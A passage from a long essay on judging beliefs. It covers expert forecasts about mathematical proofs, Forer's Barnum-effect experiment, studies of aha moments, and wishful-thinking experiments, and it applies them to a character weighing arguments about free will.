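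Neither man has much of a track record in judging how far away a proof is. Aaronson had never had such a feeling before. Fortnow admits, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and "failed to imagine" that within five years it would be finding proofs itself. He no longer predicts what it will prove next, except in the case of P versus NP. Gasarch recorded his forecasts for a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2006 he expected one by 2011, which was too early, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. By January 2026 he thought it would take another ten to twenty years, but it took months.

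The recent proofs are better evidence than either man's feelings, because other people can examine how closely the proofs are related to P ≠ NP. They make an early proof of P ≠ NP more likely than it was. Fortnow may be right that every approach he knows of is hopeless, but his forecast also depends on nobody finding a new one. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes a problem where somebody did. The question is how many colours you need to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five, he assumed it had searched for a bigger network, but it had used an entirely different method.

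### Why famous mistakes give no error rate

Writers remember Comte and 3-SAT because of how those cases ended, so the two cases are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong when they declare something impossible. Suppose that experts have declared 1,000 problems unsolvable and were wrong about 20 of them. An author who wants ten embarrassing examples for a book could find them, and could use the same ten if the experts had been wrong about 500.

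Time adds to the bias because a single discovery can refute a claim that people will never do something, but no event can confirm it. Comte's claim, for example, could only turn out false or remain unsettled. People who correctly judge a problem unsolvable therefore get no credit unless someone proves it impossible, as Wantzel did.

Estimating an error rate requires a list of problems drawn up before the answers were known. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) discuss something close to this in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 released results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Of these results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples, which refute a general claim by giving a case where it fails. This does not mean that a fifth of mathematicians' beliefs about open problems are false, because some of the claims may have had few believers, and the 372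 problems the model could make progress on may differ from the rest in how often the popular answer is right.

*On the Distribution of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette, 2013) examined how long conjectures stay open before they are proved. It could not reject a simple model in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being proved in any year, for an average wait of 100 years. On this model, a provable conjecture that dates from 1971, as P ≠ NP does, would have a 58% chance of still being open in 2026. If the probability that a proof exists started at 0.5, 55 years of failure would lower it only to 0.37.

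Hisano and Sornette warned that their data were too sparse and incomplete for firm conclusions, and that the number of mathematicians had grown greatly over the period. The events of 2026 make a constant rate even less believable. Still, Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function in 1859, and the proof came 167 years later. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Riemann as setting the proof aside after "some fleeting vain attempts". Riemann still thought it "very probable" that the hypothesis was true.

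### From mathematics to free will

Mathematicians usually have other evidence about a conjecture besides failed attempts to settle it. Pak (2020), in *What if they are all wrong?*, says they come to believe a conjecture because it holds in special cases and because it implies other conjectures they already believe. He is uneasy about the second reason, because those other conjectures often rest on the same kind of support, and a claim with many consequences may be too strong to be true. Philosophers have the same worry about a theory whose main merit is its fit with their other views. They can also test it on particular cases, but they often disagree about the verdicts.

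The history of 3-SAT does refute one general principle that Hannah might rely on, that something doesn't exist if many able people have looked for it for decades without finding it. One counterexample is enough to refute the principle, even if it is untypical.

Barrier results suggest a more useful way to think about failure in philosophy. The story of Danielle and the blond puppy works like a barrier result, because it counts against one compatibilist analysis and probably against small repairs to it, but not against other kinds of account. To match Wantzel's proof, Hannah would have to find a defect that every compatibilist account must share. Incompatibilists have tried to find one, but their arguments rely on premises about ability and responsibility that compatibilists reject, whereas nobody disputes the rules for ruler and compass.

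This is also why even an accurate error rate from mathematics would not apply to free will. When someone finds a fast algorithm, others can check that it works, and the experts who said there was none admit that they were wrong. But philosophers go on disagreeing about whether a new compatibilist account works.

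## What is subjective validation, and does it affect how people judge arguments?

Hannah rejected compatibilism because she couldn't see how it could be true, and also because the argument against it felt exactly right to her. Psychologists know most about this kind of feeling from experiments in which people read descriptions of their own character. Those experiments don't settle whether the feeling also misleads people about arguments, and the evidence on that is indirect.

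### Forer's class

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer recalls a night-club graphologist who wanted to read his handwriting. The graphologist offered his clients' agreement with his readings as proof that his method was scientific. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded.

Forer had shown something similar in his introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a personality test on topics such as hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all the sketches were identical. The sketch had thirteen statements, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life." Most of them came from an astrology book he had found at a newsstand. A quiz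 on the day he handed out the sketches gave him an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that nobody saw a neighbour's copy.

The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch described theirs. Thirteen students gave the test a 5, 25 gave it a 4 and one gave it a 3, for an average of 4.3. The sketch also averaged 4.3, though five students rated it below 4. On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, while only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had a similar one, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of them asked for copies to try on their friends.

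The students may well have been right about most of the statements, but they were wrong to give the test credit for them. Forer compares such statements to observing that a vertebrate has two eyes, which is true but doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. One student accepted only five of the thirteen statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the test 4. Across the class, students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher, but the number they accepted wasn't reliably related to how they rated the test.

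Three weeks later, Forer found a pretext to ask the 32 students who were present what ratings they had given. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower rating. None of the 32 remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer concluded that these errors protected the students' self-esteem. Ordinary forgetting is a less likely explanation, because it should also have led some of the twelve students who gave a 4 to remember a 5.

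### Three meanings of the term

Psychologists now use the term "Barnum effect" for people's tendency to rate vague descriptions that fit almost anyone as accurate accounts of themselves. It is named after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who liked to have something for everybody. In their 1980 book *The Psychology of the Psychic*, David Marks and Richard Kammann used the broader term "subjective validation", which writers have since defined in at least three ways.

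Marks's *Subjective validation* (2024) defines the term as considering a statement correct because it has personal meaning. The Skeptic's Dictionary entry defines it in much the same way and gives the example of a medium who announces the message "I do not walk alone". The client thinks of someone who used a wheelchair before she died, and takes the message to come from her. Other writers use the term for seeing two unrelated events as connected because a belief requires it, as when someone dreams of a friend, gets a call from him the next day and concludes that the dream foretold it. A third definition is keeping a belief despite clear evidence against it.

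Here the term covers only the first two definitions. The third describes a different error, which psychologists usually call belief perseverance. Either error can occur without the other, since a person can keep believing a refuted claim that has no personal meaning for her, or find personal meaning in a horoscope that nobody has refuted.

The difference matters for a study by Marks, which used the third definition and is summarised in Fundação Bial's *Assessing the relationship between subjective validation, personality characteristics and beliefs*. The 120 participants were interested in the paranormal or believed they were psychic. They guessed the symbols on Zener cards, which have five possible symbols, so 20% of guesses should be right by chance. The researchers arranged for participants to be right about 40% of the time in the first 20 guesses and less often in the next 20. Participants'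 confidence during the second 20 guesses correlated at .64 with belief in their own psychic powers, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

This is a strong relation, but it doesn't show that the believers reasoned badly. Eight hits in 20 are about eight times as probable for someone who can name 40% of the cards as for someone who is guessing. If the second block then brought four hits, the number expected from guessing, that result would be about six times as probable for a guesser. The two results would almost cancel out, so a person who started as a believer could reasonably finish as one. To find an error, we would need to know how far each person's confidence should have fallen and how far it did. The study also measured confidence in card guesses, so it can't show whether personal meaning makes a statement seem true.

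### What makes people accept a vague description

By the mid-1980s psychologists had repeated Forer's demonstration many times with variations, and Dickson and Kelly reviewed the results in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985). People usually rate a description as more accurate if the experimenter says it is for them in particular rather than true of people in general. They also prefer flattering descriptions, especially if they score high on need for approval.

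The status of the person who delivers the description has a limited effect on how people judge it. In one experiment, students gave personality tests to their friends and admitted that they were beginners, yet 75% of the friends rated the sketch as good or excellent. High status did make people more willing to accept unfavourable descriptions. Presenting the description as a computer printout rather than in handwriting made no reliable difference. People were also no more impressed by longer tests, and in one study the shortest version got the best ratings for accuracy and depth.

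Dickson and Kelly dispute that this shows gullibility. People accept many of the statements because the statements are true of them, and few would accept "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey." When Roger Greene asked students separately whether a sketch was accurate and whether it described them as unique individuals, they said it was accurate but would fit their classmates just as well. In a later experiment, Greene and a colleague found that people rated vague sketches as more accurate than genuine results from an established personality test, but less specific to them. However, people who are asked only about accuracy often then trust the test, as Forer's students did.

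Newer evidence suggests that students have not become much harder to fool. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students from five cohorts took a brief fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Of these, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists.

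### Would it also fit if it were false?

Suppose that descriptions of a certain kind feel fitting to a reader 85% of the time when they are true of her and 80% of the time when they are false. (Both figures are invented.) She starts with a probability of 0.5 that a given description is true, reads it and feels that it fits. The likelihood ratio is 85/80, or about 1.06, and the new probability is

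0.85/(0.85 + 0.80) ≈ 0.52

So she has learned almost nothing, even though true descriptions nearly always feel right to her. If false descriptions felt right only 10% of the time, the same feeling would raise her probability to 0.89. Thirteen statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise it from 0.5 to about 0.69 if her reactions to them were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who reads one statement generously will read the others generously too.

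People often report how accurate a medium's reading seemed to the person it was meant for, but leave out how accurate it seemed to others. The Skeptic's Dictionary describes a test in which the psychologist Gary Schwartz asked a medium in Arizona to contact the dead husband of a woman in England. The woman rated the transcript 73% accurate, and Schwartz called this extraordinarily high. But he doesn't mention sending the same transcript to other widows, and without their ratings nobody can tell whether 73% is high.

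The second percentage isn't always close to the first. In another of Greene's experiments, students received two profiles based on a real personality test, their own and one with all their scores reversed. Senior and graduate students could reliably pick out their own. Second-year students could not in the first experiment, though a later one suggested that they had some ability to do it. A feeling of fit can therefore be worth something when a description is specific enough to be wrong. (Blind matching of this sort is also a way of checking how much the feeling is worth.)

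### From character sketches to arguments

None of these studies asked people to judge an argument, so applying them to Hannah is an extrapolation. Part of Forer's criticism is that a sketch that fits everyone is useless because it can't tell people apart. That clearly doesn't apply to a premise about free will, which is supposed to hold for everyone.

The argument Hannah likes may be vague in a similar way, though. Forer's students read that they sometimes had "serious doubts" about their decisions, and each could supply a decision of their own. The argument depends on the phrase "could have done otherwise", which philosophers have understood in several ways. If Hannah thinks of last spring each time she reads it, she may not notice whether it means the same thing in both premises. She might accept that a free person could have done otherwise in one sense, and that determinism rules out doing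 otherwise in another sense. Each premise would then feel true, but the conclusion wouldn't follow. This isn't an objection to incompatibilists who have written about the argument at length, because they say which sense they mean.

To test directly whether subjective validation affects how people judge arguments, researchers would need arguments of known quality. They could set some sound and unsound arguments in the reader's own life and others in a stranger's, then see whether readers found the personal ones more convincing. The closest available experiments are about a different reason why something can feel true.

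### "Free will is a powerful oinliusl"

An aha moment is the sudden feeling of pleasure and certainty that comes with a new idea. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested whether it can make an unrelated statement seem true. They gave 300 people statements in which one word was an anagram, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea" (which is false, because the islands belong to Australia). According to Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, there were 26 statements, half of them false, and participants had 20 seconds to solve each anagram before they saw the answer. They then reported whether they had had an aha moment and rated how true the statement was. Participants solved about 60% of the anagrams and rated those statements as truer than the ones they hadn't solved, whether or not the statements were true. Ratings were higher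 still when the solution had come with an aha moment.

Solving an anagram gives no evidence about who owns the Cocos Islands, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ratings should not have changed.

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) tested more philosophical claims. Two samples of 1,500 Americans rated fifteen claims that are hard to prove or refute, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). The last word of each claim was scrambled, except for a control group, which saw the claims without anagrams.

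| Average truth rating | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| No anagram | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Anagram, no aha moment | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram with aha moment | 7.21 | 7.34 |

The midpoint of the scale is 6.5, so on average the claims went from seeming slightly false to seeming slightly true. Part of the rise occurred without any aha moment. The rest is harder to interpret, because the researchers could not control who had an aha moment on which claim. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may guess the scrambled word faster and enjoy solving it more. In that case, her belief would cause the aha moment rather than result from it.

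Laukkonen and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that claims people generally found believable produced aha moments about as often as claims they didn't. This suggests that differences between the claims don't explain the effect, but each person may still have had more aha moments on the claims she personally agreed with. The second reply is an experiment in which some participants solved the anagram ten seconds before they saw the claim. Aha moments made no reliable difference to their ratings, which averaged 6.20 with one and 6.02 without. For participants who solved the anagram within the claim, the ratings were 7.54 and 6.60. The researchers concluded that the feeling has to coincide with the claim to affect its rating. But the delay group also solved the anagram without the claim in front of them, so their opinion of the claim could not have helped them, and both explanations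 therefore predict this result.

Comparing whole groups gives firmer evidence, because people were assigned to them at random. People who worked on the anagram within the claim rated it 6.94 on average, about one point higher than people who solved the anagram earlier or only after giving their ratings. Something about completing a claim oneself makes it seem truer, though the aha moment may be only part of the reason.

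Hannah also worked something out when she saw that the argument's conclusion follows from its two premises, and she may have felt a flash of insight. The conclusion does follow, if the key phrase keeps its meaning. But a valid argument can have a false premise, and the pleasure of seeing how the steps connect is no evidence that the premises are true. Nobody in these experiments made that particular mistake, but people who find a claim about free will more believable because they solved an anagram might easily make it.

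### When an insight is a good sign

People have good reason to trust aha moments on puzzles. Big Think's *'A-ha!' Moments vs. Analysis* reports an experiment by Carola Salvi and colleagues. People had 15 seconds for each problem and then said whether they had solved it by insight or by analysis. Insight answers were right 93.7% of the time and analytic ones 78.3%. The time limit may have widened the gap, because people working step by step could guess from a half-finished answer when time ran out, while people waiting for an insight may have had nothing to guess from.

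In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, about 435 people looked for a word that goes with three others. Their answers were right 63% of the time when they came by insight and 38% when they came by analysis. On a harder task called TriBond, the figures were 38% and 19%, so answers that came by insight were again more likely to be right, but most of them were wrong.

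*Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée Tourangeau, 2022) discusses a proposal by Amory Danek and Salvi that a solution is likely to be correct if it comes with a feeling of insight. But in an earlier study, *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 people 37 magic tricks and asked them how each one worked, and some people had aha moments about wrong solutions. Magic tricks are a useful test because a wrong explanation can account for much of what the viewer saw. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* describes a trick in which a ball vanishes from under a cup and then reappears there. The magician uses two identical balls. A viewer who notices only that the magician never had the ball in his hand has explained how it vanished, but not how it came back.

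Researchers can also produce false insights on purpose. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, participants had aha moments about wrong solutions when an anagram looked like a word they had been primed to think of. These false insights felt weaker on average than true ones, so the strength of the feeling gave some indication of whether a solution was right. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found in *The illusion of insight* that detailed warnings about the effect reduced false aha moments but did not eliminate them.

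### Questions with no answer key

In *The Aha! Glow* (2026), McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues compared puzzles that have one right answer with tasks that have none. A hundred people solved 30 word puzzles (which word goes with "cottage", "swiss" and "cake"?) and thought of unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer, they rated their feeling of insight from 0 to 10. Two judges scored the uses for creativity without knowing these ratings.

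On the word puzzles, the strength of the insight had an average correlation of .59 with being right. On the open-ended task, its correlation with the judges' scores was only .16. The strength of the insight accounted for 48% of the variation in people's creativity ratings of their own ideas, but about 2% of the variation in the judges' ratings.

The two judges agreed well enough that noise in their scores could have lowered the correlation only slightly. But creativity is partly a matter of taste, so they may still have valued the wrong things, in which case the participants' insights were better than the judges rated them.

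McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. The participants rated their ideas again six months later. For ideas that had come with an aha moment, the writers' ratings fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. The researchers treat writing as open-ended and physics as closer to a puzzle with one solution, and conclude that insight makes people overrate their ideas mainly in open-ended work. I would put less weight on this result because a more mundane explanation also fits the diaries.

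Extreme ratings tend to move back towards the average, whatever caused them. Ratings of the writers' aha ideas started highest and were the only ones to fall, while ratings of the physicists' other ideas started lowest, at 3.16, and rose the most.

Free will is not much like either task. The question of whether compatibilism is true presumably has a right answer, unlike the task of listing uses for a brick. But nobody can check an answer to it in a second, as they can check "cheese" by saying "cottage cheese, Swiss cheese, cheesecake". Insights on word puzzles may be right so often partly because people can quickly check and discard a wrong word before they feel sure of it.

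The theory that Laukkonen and colleagues favour suggests a further reason. They think an idea feels like an insight when it fits what a person has already learned. If so, the feeling is only as reliable as that learning. English speakers have learned correctly that people say "cottage cheese", so it is a good sign when an idea fits what they know. But what Hannah has learned about choice and blame includes assumptions that compatibilists dispute, and an argument could fit those assumptions and still be unsound. The mathematician John Nash, who suffered from delusions, said that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did", though he could check the mathematical ones by proof.

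None of this shows that insights about philosophy are usually wrong. A philosopher who has spent years finding mistakes in arguments may well have learned to sense when an argument is good, but without agreed answers, nobody can measure how often she is right.

### Feeling that one understands

An argument can also feel right because a person thinks she understands it better than she does. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how everyday things such as zips and flush toilets work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of them and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because many people found as they wrote that they could not fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge,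 such as the names of capital cities or the plots of films.

Hannah believes she understands how determinism would take away her control. If she tried to write down each step from "the past and the laws of nature settled what I would do" to "I had no control over it", she might find a gap where she had felt certain. This too is an extrapolation, since a philosophical argument is not a mechanism and its steps may already be written down. Finding a gap would lower her estimate of how well she understands the argument. But someone else might be able to fill it, and her conclusion could be right even if she can't explain it, just as most people who can't explain how a flush toilet works are right that it flushes.

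## Does wanting something to be true make people believe it?

Hannah also wants the argument against compatibilism to be sound, because then she would not be to blame for telling her friend's secret. Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to prove that a wish like hers can affect what a person believes. Their results depend on what people hope for, how clear the evidence is and even how the question is worded.

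### Why the question is hard to test

In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. As Krizan and Windschitl point out, such figures don't show that wishes changed anyone's expectations. What voters knew about a candidate may have led them both to favour him and to expect him to win. Some voters may also have come to favour Roosevelt because they expected him to win.

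Self-image is a further complication. People who have just bet on a horse become more confident that it will win. A win would earn them money, but it would also show that they are good judges of horses. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, notes that their confidence may come from a wish to think well of themselves. In another study Mayraz discusses, people playing the plaintiff in a lawsuit predicted a larger award from the judge than people playing the defendant. Each side may simply have concentrated on the arguments it would need and remembered those best.

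Hannah wants an excuse, already had opinions about choice and blame, and would like to think of herself as a loyal friend. Nobody could tell from her evening which of these made the argument convincing. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people want to be true.

### Cards and wheat prices

In a 1951 experiment, children drew cards from packs containing a known share of picture cards. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The difference was much smaller in a repeat with university students. Across all the packs, they expected a marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% of the time when it lost them.

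Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such games of chance. Across 12 samples totaling 841 adults, the odds that a person predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high if the outcome was desirable. But in nine samples where people instead rated the outcome's likelihood or their confidence in it, desirability had an average effect of almost exactly zero. In five samples where people judged the likelihood of more natural events, desirability had a small effect.

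The effect on predictions is therefore weaker evidence of wishful thinking than it seems. If half the cards are pictures, "picture" and "no picture" are equally good guesses, so a player who names the card she hopes for has made no mistake. The effect tended to be largest with such packs. The children were wrong to predict a picture when nine cards in ten were plain, but nobody rewarded them for being right, so they may have been saying what they hoped for.

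Mayraz designed an experiment to avoid these problems. In it, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of what they thought were wheat prices and predicted the price on a later date. Half were "Farmers", who would earn more if the price turned out high, and half were "Bakers", who would earn more if it turned out low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy. The roles were assigned at random, so the two groups should have started with similar opinions about prices, and a high price would not make anyone look clever.

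On average, Farmers predicted a price £452 higher than Bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. A cautious Farmer had a reason to predict a low price instead, because she would then get a bonus if her wheat sold badly. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted that they had not always reported their best guess. With them included, the gap was £390.

The gap did not shrink when the maximum bonus was raised from £1 to £5, but it was smaller on charts where students felt less uncertain. The bias was larger among students who were generally confident in their predictions, and among those who believed that financial prices can be predicted. This suggests that the bias did not come just from students who thought the task impossible and named the price they wanted.

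This result may not be robust. When Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez repeated the experiment, people leaned the opposite way, towards the price that would hurt them.

### Toy cars and robots

Hannah is uncertain whether compatibilism is true only because she doesn't know enough, which psychologists call epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a drawn card will be a picture card is aleatory, because the outcome is a matter of chance. In an earlier experiment that tested only epistemic uncertainty, people answered trivia questions, such as whether a whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and stood to gain money if a particular answer was correct. Overall, the money had no reliable effect on their answers. It affected them only on questions so hard that people could see no reason to favour either option.

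Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, report six studies that combined the two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, 53 students predicted the winners of races between toy cars. Each student was randomly assigned to the blue or the yellow team and earned points towards a snack whenever her team's car won. Before each race, she could pick up and examine both cars.

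| Which car looked faster | Yellow team's members who predicted yellow | Blue team's members who predicted yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 10% | 2% |
| Neither | 75% | 43% |
| Yellow | 85% | 83% |

When one car looked faster, nearly all the students predicted that it would win, whichever team they were on. The wish had a large effect only when the cars looked evenly matched. Across the six studies, the effect of the wish was large, and generally larger when the evidence was balanced.

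The researchers had also expected more wishful thinking when luck played a larger part, because a prediction about a race full of accidents feels more like a guess. To test this, they ran half the races on smooth tracks and half on a board covered with bumps and posts. Students recognised that the bumpy course involved far more chance, but their bias was about the same on both.

The last two studies used an online game in which two robots each brought back a grid of coloured squares. The 256 participants saw the grids for four seconds and predicted which robot would win. If their own robot lost, they had to do the dull task of finding spelling mistakes. In one version, the robot with more squares of a certain colour won, so luck played no part and anyone with enough time could have counted the squares. Even then, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to pick a robot if it was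 theirs. Adding luck increased this somewhat. So wishes can affect people's answers even when a question has a definite answer, as long as they cannot easily see it.

### "Will win" and "more likely to win"

All these participants had to name a winner. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested whether this requirement matters. They assigned each of 269 students a team by coin toss and promised them a candy bar if that team won. The students watched a video from late in a women's college basketball game. It stopped with ten seconds left, when the red team was one point ahead but the white team had the ball.

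Some students then predicted which team would win, and 75% named their own. The others judged which team was more likely to win, and only 49% named their own. Both questions had the same two possible answers, and anyone who thinks that white is more likely to win should also predict that white will win.

A second experiment used pictures from an obstacle race in which one runner, Hobie, led throughout and another, Cody, was close behind. Among students supporting Cody, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% said that he was more likely to win. Among Hobie's supporters, the wording of the question made no difference, because the evidence already favored their runner.

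Park and colleagues attribute the gap to how people interpret each question. In a separate study, people thought a colleague was asking for a hunch more when the question was "Which team will win?" than when it was "Which team is more likely to win?" Someone may therefore say, out of hope or loyalty, that Cody will win even though they know he is behind.

This explanation doesn't account for all the bias. In the race experiment, 68% of students still named their own runner when asked who was more likely to win, although that wording eliminated the bias in the basketball experiment. The researchers suggest this may be because the race participants, who had been told beforehand that they would be making a prediction, viewed the pictures in a biased way from the start.

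Hannah's statement "compatibilism is false" is more like "Cody will win" than like an estimate of probability. If someone asked her how probable compatibilism is, she might answer more cautiously. Part of what looks like a biased belief would then be a way of speaking. Nobody has tested this on questions like hers.

### Electric shocks

Hannah wants to be rid of guilt, which is a different sort of wish from hoping for something as small as a snack. The best evidence about wishes to escape something unpleasant comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024).

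In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore a device on one wrist that could give them a mild electric shock. A striped pattern flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. The dangerous tilt was left on some trials and right on others. When it appeared, a shock followed within eight seconds one time in three. The shock did not depend on the person's answer, so the best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

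People got 72.3% of the harmless patterns right but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. They were slightly too ready to think they had seen the harmless tilt. The researchers then replaced the shocks with losses of money and tried other tasks. In one, people judged a series of eight patterns, and in another they decided whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

| Experiment | Participants | What people stood to lose or gain | Percentage points by which accuracy was higher when the welcome answer was correct |
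|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single pattern | 60 | Electric shock | 4 |
| 2. Single pattern | 221 | Loss of money | 17 |
| 3. Eight patterns | 426 | Loss of money | 4 |
| 4. Dots | 407 | Loss of money | 8 |
| 5. Single pattern | 300 | Loss of money | 14 |
| 5. Single pattern | 300 | Gain of money | −5 |

Two other explanations fit the results poorly. One is that people secretly believed their answer could prevent the loss, but 81% of those whom the researchers asked knew that it couldn't, and they showed nearly as much bias as the rest. The other is that fear made people clumsy. If it had, they should have done better with no threat than they did on average under threat. They did slightly better in one experiment and about equally well in another, so clumsiness could explain only a small part of the gap.

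Ambiguity increased the bias in all of the first four experiments. With shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest ones. This agrees with the results from the toy cars and the wheat charts. It suggests that the bias may be stronger when people think about free will, where the evidence is seldom as clear as an obviously tilted pattern.

The researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer from £0.05 to as much as £10. People took longer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments neither their accuracy nor their bias changed reliably. In the task with dots, people could count them. Among participants who said they sometimes counted, a larger bonus reduced the bias. The 36 who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. So wanting to be accurate seems to help when people can use the extra effort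 to get better evidence, but not when they can only concentrate harder on an impression they already have.

Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but did not reliably increase the bias. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the comfort of a false belief against its drawbacks. They suggest that the process is closer to automatic, with people believing what they want to as far as the evidence allows.

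In the last experiment, the researchers told half the participants that they would start with £16 and lose £0.50 for each bad pattern, and told the others that they would start with nothing and gain £0.50 for each good one. Both groups could expect the same earnings, but only the first showed wishful thinking, while the second leaned slightly towards the unwelcome answer. The researchers think losses lead to wishful thinking because they cause anxiety. They also suggest that people in the second group were hedging, since answering "no gain" would at least earn them an accuracy bonus if they gained nothing else. This lean was small and unreliable among people who said they liked taking risks, which fits the hedging explanation. If losses do encourage wishful thinking more than gains, this may explain why older experiments, which mostly offered prizes, found so little of it.

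### Three ways for a wish to affect a judgment

Suppose Hannah wants incompatibilism to be true and reads articles on free will to make up her mind. Her wish could lower her standard of proof for incompatibilism. She might accept it after two good arguments but demand five before accepting compatibilism. Even if she judged every argument fairly, she would be too likely to end up an incompatibilist.

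The wish could also bias her search. She might pick articles at random from a set in which half support each side, stop if the first supports incompatibilism, and read one more if it doesn't. Everything she reads would then support incompatibilism half the time and oppose it only a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, she would read one of each. People at risk of Huntington's disease may do something similar when they put off the genetic test and remain optimistic, though it is hard to tell from such cases what causes the optimism.

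Or the wish could bias how she interprets the evidence, so that an argument that supports neither side seems to her to support incompatibilism.

You could not tell from her final answer which of these had happened. Psychologists can learn more if they also measure how long people take to answer, using a drift-diffusion model. The model treats a decision as a running score. Each piece of evidence pushes the score up or down, with a lot of random noise, until it reaches an upper or lower limit and the person gives the corresponding answer. The drift is the score's average direction and speed.

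In a simplified version with invented numbers, each piece of evidence moves the score by one point. A person predicts the outcome she wants if the score reaches +10, and the other outcome if it reaches −10. The evidence is evenly balanced. A lower standard of proof gives the desired answer a two-point head start. Biased intake means she counts 51% of the pieces of evidence in its favour instead of 50%.

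| | How often she predicts what she wants | Average number of scraps before she does | Average number before she predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wish | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Lower standard of proof | 60% | 85 | 112 |
| Biased intake | 60% | 99 | 99 |

Both biases lead to the same predictions, but only the head start makes welcome answers quicker than unwelcome ones. A tiny bias in interpreting each piece of evidence has as much effect as a fairly large head start, because it applies repeatedly.

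In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026) applied a model of this type to predictions by 147 people. Participants saw grids of squares in two colours and predicted the colour of a square that would be picked at random. The researchers made some colours more desirable than others and varied how many squares had the desired colour. They found that participants needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, and also saw the evidence as more favourable to that colour than it was.

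The second finding is more worrying for Hannah, because she can decide to hold both answers to the same standard but can't easily correct for evidence that already looks different to her. However, the study doesn't fully separate biased search from biased intake, since someone who looks more often at the squares she is hoping for would also collect evidence for them faster.

In the basketball experiment, the bias entered even later. Students watched the game before they learned whether they would be asked who would win or who was more likely to win. The answers to the two questions must therefore have diverged mostly when students chose a reply, though some may have gone back over what they remembered.

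### A motive or just a prior belief?

Some psychologists doubt that a motive is needed to explain results like these. People often dismiss evidence against what they believe, and they could do so even without wanting the belief to be true. This looks like wishful thinking when the belief is also a comfortable one.

Suppose two readers see a report that a certain claim is false. Both think at first that there is a 50% chance that the source is reliable, meaning that it always reports the truth. Otherwise it might as well toss a coin. Anna gives the claim a prior probability of 0.9. By her lights, a reliable source would call the claim false with probability 0.1 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is reliable is now

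(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

Ben starts with a prior of 0.1 for the same claim. He therefore expects a reliable source to call it false with probability 0.9, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.64 that this source is reliable. Anna now thinks the source is probably worthless and Ben thinks it is probably good, although neither of them cares whether the claim is true. Anna isn't being stubborn either, since she lowers her probability for the claim from 0.9 to 0.75.

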